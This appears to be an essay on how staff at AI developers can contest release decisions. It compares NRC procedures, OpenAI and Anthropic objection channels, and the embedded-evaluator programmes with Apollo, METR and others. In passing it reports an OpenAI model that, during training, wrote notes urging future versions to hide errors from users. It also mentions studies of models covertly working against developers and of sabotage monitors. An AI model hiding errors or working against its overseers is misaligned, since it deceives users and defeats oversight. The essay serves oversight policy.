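An AI developer could copy the independent panel and the written reasons, but the 120-day limit would be too long. That is about 17 weeks, and a leading model typically keeps its lead for only seven. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) urged the NRC to handle these opinions faster and to let people resolve them without escalation. Non-concurrence suits a model release better, because the objection stays attached to the draft. A tester could add a page of objections to the recommendation sent to the chief executive, who would have to answer them before approving the launch.

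### Internal channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes no way for a tester to appeal a Safety Advisory Group recommendation that she thinks is wrong. She can report a suspected breach of the law or company rules, anonymously if she likes, under OpenAI's October 2024 Raising Concerns Policy. The policy forbids retaliation, and the framework lets staff use it to raise concerns about how the company carries out the framework.

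Anthropic promised a similar channel in its 2024 and 2025 policies. Staff could anonymously report a breach of the safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared the final say on releases with the chief executive. A report about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. It made sense for the officer to receive reports about a missed test, but it was awkward for him to receive a complaint about a release he had just approved.

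Both channels work best when someone has broken a rule. If Vaughan is right that NASA followed its procedures, a channel for reporting breaches would have been little use to Boisjoly, because he thought the decision was wrong, not that it broke a rule. A tester who believes a threshold is too loose has the same problem and needs a way to contest a judgement, like the one the NRC's staff have.

An internal audit team could check whether the channels work. *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that would assess the company's risk management and report to the board, so that executives couldn't filter its findings. Objectors could then talk to a colleague whose job didn't depend on the launch. But the auditors would still work for the company, and a board that trusted management might not act on their report.

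Outside reviewers would be harder to ignore. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent body might check that a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic had already promised such a review about once a year in its policy, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. This limit makes the review easier to carry out, but a company could pass by following a bad procedure.

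| Arrangement | Who decides | Can the objector appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC differing opinion | Head of the office concerned, after a panel reports | Yes, to the most senior staff official |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his designate | No published route for a tester, though a board committee can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | The company, after it investigates | No clear published route inside the company, but staff can go to a regulator |
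| Anthropic's noncompliance reporting | Responsible Scaling Officer | To the board, if the report concerns that officer |
| Internal audit or outside review | The board or management, on the reviewer's findings | Not directly |

None of these arrangements lets an individual stop a decision. The Future of Life Institute's scores for whistleblowing provisions don't measure whether anyone can. A more useful score would record how many objections staff raised in a year, how many days each took to answer, and how many led to a change. Companies could publish those figures without revealing secrets, much as the NRC has.

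### How many people it should take to stop a release

Executives have a good reason not to give every employee a veto, because with enough cautious people, somebody will object to almost anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five testers review each model, and each independently objects to 5 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. The share of each kind that gets released depends heavily on how many objections it takes to stop a release.

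| Objections needed | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 68% |

Requiring two objections to stop a model avoids most false alarms and still catches most dangers, but it works much less well when testers are afraid to speak. Suppose the testers have just watched the company dismiss a colleague, and each now dares to object to only 20 per cent of dangerous models. The two-person rule then stops 26 per cent of those models instead of 91 per cent.

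Real testers share information and a boss, so their judgements aren't independent and the true figures would be less neat. Still, a sensible compromise would let any one tester hold a release for a few days, and any two hold it until someone outside the launch team had answered their objections in writing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts resembles the short hold, but it covers training and testing, and the company has announced nothing comparable for releases.

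### OpenAI's four embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a developer, with access to its models, data and staff. In September 2026 Altman followed Amodei in promising to bring in embedded evaluators, and said they would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
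|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
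| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and partly trained models. This is much more than outsiders could see a year earlier. Apollo's question is also serious. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its models had begun during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

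Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

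Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to save computing power. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, and OpenAI declines. If the logs fall within the agreed scope, Apollo can check them and publish. If they don't, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and that this limits its conclusions. But it can't reveal what the engineer said, so readers wouldn't know whether the missing information mattered.

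The engineer might never speak to the assessors. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee whose managers have overruled her may be missing from the approved list. She then couldn't take her objection to the assessors without the company knowing, and few would try that after the October dismissals.

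Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

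The critics are right that this isn't what Altman pledged. No employee works under an agreement that restricts her to one training run or a list of approved colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. METR asked to study internal incidents, of which California's attorney general counts 80, but OpenAI agreed to something narrower. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. But he welcomes the programme as a first step, and a pilot is a reasonable way to begin if the next phase is broader. Transluce plans a follow-up in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is where an overruled objection would show up.

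### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the same promise, though so far with only one evaluator, a commercial partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators who could watch models being developed, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could pay for a lot of testing, but Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less free to alarm them than a nonprofit is.

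Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

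METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The last exclusion matters because the dispute at OpenAI over monitorability was about architecture. If Anthropic's staff objected to a new design for the same reason, METR might see the design's effects in tests but would have trouble judging the objection.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report under the new arrangement, shows the value and limits of the right to publish. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a respectable reason when a report is meant to reduce the danger of a race. But outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust, and METR wrote that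 much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned of this problem six weeks earlier. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's claims the way an accountant verifies its books, and that the field can't develop standards if it must rely on experts' private judgement. Embedded evaluators can still help an objector by asking management about her concern without naming her. They can't stop a release, but they can make it more embarrassing if they publish in time.

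### Advice for someone with a worrying result

An individual has to object under whatever procedure her employer already has. The older cases suggest some ways to make an objection harder to dismiss, although many of the people who used them were overruled anyway.

Safety staff should get managers to agree on a stopping threshold before anyone sees the results. By the time Thiokol's Allan McDonald asked his engineers for a minimum launch temperature, any number they gave would decide whether the shuttle Challenger flew the next day. Had they proposed 53°F the previous summer, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, couldn't have complained that they were inventing a rule the night before a launch. There is no clear case of an agreed threshold stopping a launch that managers badly wanted. NASA waived its own constraint on the O-rings for six flights, and AI developers can rewrite their safety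 frameworks. But once a threshold is agreed, managers who want to go ahead despite it at least have to change the rule openly.

An objection should also take the form of a recommendation, with the conditions that would change it. NASA didn't take Rockwell's vague warning about ice on the Challenger launch pad as a no. Rocha phrased his first request for photographs of Columbia as a question, and even wrote "beg". A tester could write: "I recommend that we don't release this model until the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. It now catches 60. I think we can fix this in three weeks. If we can't wait, we should release the model without access to outside tools." An executive can disagree with that, but she can't mistake it for a general worry, and she has a less drastic option than cancelling the release. Clarity isn't enough, though, since Thiokol's first recommendation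 on the evening before the Challenger launch was clear and was still overruled.

It also helps to put the objection in writing and send it. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 got him an official but understaffed team, and later made it impossible to claim that nobody had known. Rocha's email did nothing for Columbia because he did not send it. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring are credible partly because reporters have seen their messages. But the dismissals of October 2026 show how easily a company can use an employee's messages against her. She is safer if she uses approved systems, sticks to facts, and does not take copies of confidential files.

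Support from colleagues can make an objection more persuasive and the objector less exposed. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after everyone else in the room had deliberately given a wrong answer. They gave way to the majority about 37 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Judging lines is very different from opposing an employer, and the evidence from industry is thinner. At Thiokol only Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing during the caucus, and nobody knows whether six objectors would have done better than two. Signing an objection together gives at least some protection, because a company would find it harder to dismiss six testers than one.

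Before a safety employee discloses anything outside the company, even to a safety group that her managers know about, she should talk to her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers work for the company. Frances Haugen had help from Whistleblower Aid, a legal nonprofit, and sent complaints to the SEC as well as giving documents to the press. Facebook criticised her but didn't sue her. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised his conversations with Greenblatt, and he still lost his job. A lawyer might have told him to get the permission in writing, including what it covered. These two cases don't prove that legal advice works, and the people it persuaded to keep quiet never appear in the record. But statutory protection depends on what someone reports and to whom, and she can't take a disclosure back if she sent it to the wrong place.
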